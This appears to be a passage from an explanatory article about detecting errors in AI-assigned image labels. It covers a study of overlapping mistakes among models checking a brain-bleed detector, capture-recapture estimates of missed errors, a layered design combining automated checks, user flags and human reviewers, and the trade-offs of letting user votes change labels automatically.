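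Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, give an example of overlapping errors between models, rather than between a model and users. They used five models to check a commercial detector of bleeding in the head. The detector was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. On 138 of these, or 23 per cent, all five models made the same mistake. If each model had independently been wrong on a fifth of the scans, all five would be expected to share less than one of the 592 errors. The shared errors were mostly on very small bleeds or features that looked like bleeding.

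At least one of the five models disagreed with the detector on the other 454 errors, but also on 848 scans that the detector had got right, so only about a third of these disagreements were detector errors. Fang and colleagues used stricter rules to reduce the false alarms. Even so, when they assumed that 5 per cent of patients had a bleed, questioning the detector's negative results raised false alarms on 1.4 per cent of cases and improved accuracy by only 0.4 per cent in relative terms.

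It is tempting to estimate the number of undetected errors from the overlap between two checks, as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice:

estimated errors = (found by the first check × found by the second) / found by both

If the checks are independent, the estimate is 70 × 60 / 42 = 100, which is correct. If they overlap fully, it is 70 × 60 / 60 = 70, which leaves out the 30 errors that both checks miss. Agarwal and colleagues reject this method for appeals and audits because an obvious mistake is more likely to turn up in both. The same is probably true of pictures, since an obvious bucket is easy for both a shopper and a second model to recognise.

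### A layered design

In a shop, the automated check can run before display and hold back doubtful labels for human reviewers. Customers then see the remaining pictures, and the user check watches their reactions. Since every displayed label has passed the automated check, a flag from the user check means that the two disagree, and a reviewer decides. With the numbers above and independent checks, the result is:

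| Stage | Labels sent to reviewers | Errors among them | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check before display | 565 | 70 | 30 |
| User check after display | 300 | 18 | 12 |

Only 6 per cent of the flags in the second stage are justified, compared with 17 per cent if the user check had worked alone. The share is lower because the automated check has already removed most of the errors, not because users have become worse at noticing them. The user check may still be worth keeping, even though 94 per cent of these flags are false alarms. At the earlier cost of about three cents for three quick votes per picture, reviewing all 300 pictures costs about $9, or 50 cents for each error found.

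If the two stages miss the same errors, the second stage finds none of the remaining 30. Reviewers would then reject nearly every flag, as they also would if hardly any errors were left. To tell these cases apart, the operator should have annotators check a random sample of the displayed labels, including those no user has questioned.

Holding pictures back also has drawbacks. Of the 565 doubtful labels, 495 are correct, and shoppers cannot object to labels on pictures they cannot see. If reviewers are slow, the shop may do better to display most of these pictures and hold back only the most doubtful. A hospital or a carmaker should be less willing to do this, because there the automated check and the professional on the spot have to prevent the harm. The record of their disagreements is mainly useful for improving the system later.

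### Letting users change labels

The operator could skip the reviewers and let user signals change labels automatically. This is faster and cheaper, and reviewing every flag may be unrealistic with hundreds of millions of pictures. Delay also does harm, because people keep seeing a wrong label until someone corrects it. Pl@ntNet already lets weighted votes replace a plant's name, and the voting improved its labels.

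The main argument against changing labels automatically is that errors are rare. In the example with 10,000 labels, changing every label that the user check flags would correct at most 60 errors and spoil 297 correct labels. Automatic changes are also attractive to attackers, and a wrong change may hide a picture from the people who would have objected. If the system then trains on the new labels, the mistake can spread to other pictures.

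Automatic changes can be much safer if both checks must flag a label first. A shop that displays doubtful pictures could use this rule, which would correct up to 42 errors and spoil about 15 correct labels if the checks are independent. If the checks overlap fully, the rule would again spoil 297 correct labels. An operator should therefore measure the overlap before relying on it.

Whether a change needs a reviewer also depends on its consequences. When someone removes a stranger's picture from an album of pictures of a friend, a photo app should apply the change at once, because the album belongs to the user and nobody else is affected. Moving a product a few places down the page is easy to undo, but removing it from sale, or changing a label that other people rely on for their safety, should require a reviewer.

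For cases in between, the operator can first run the rule for a few weeks without letting it change any labels. Annotators can then check a random sample of the changes it would have made and count how many labels would have been corrected and how many made wrong.
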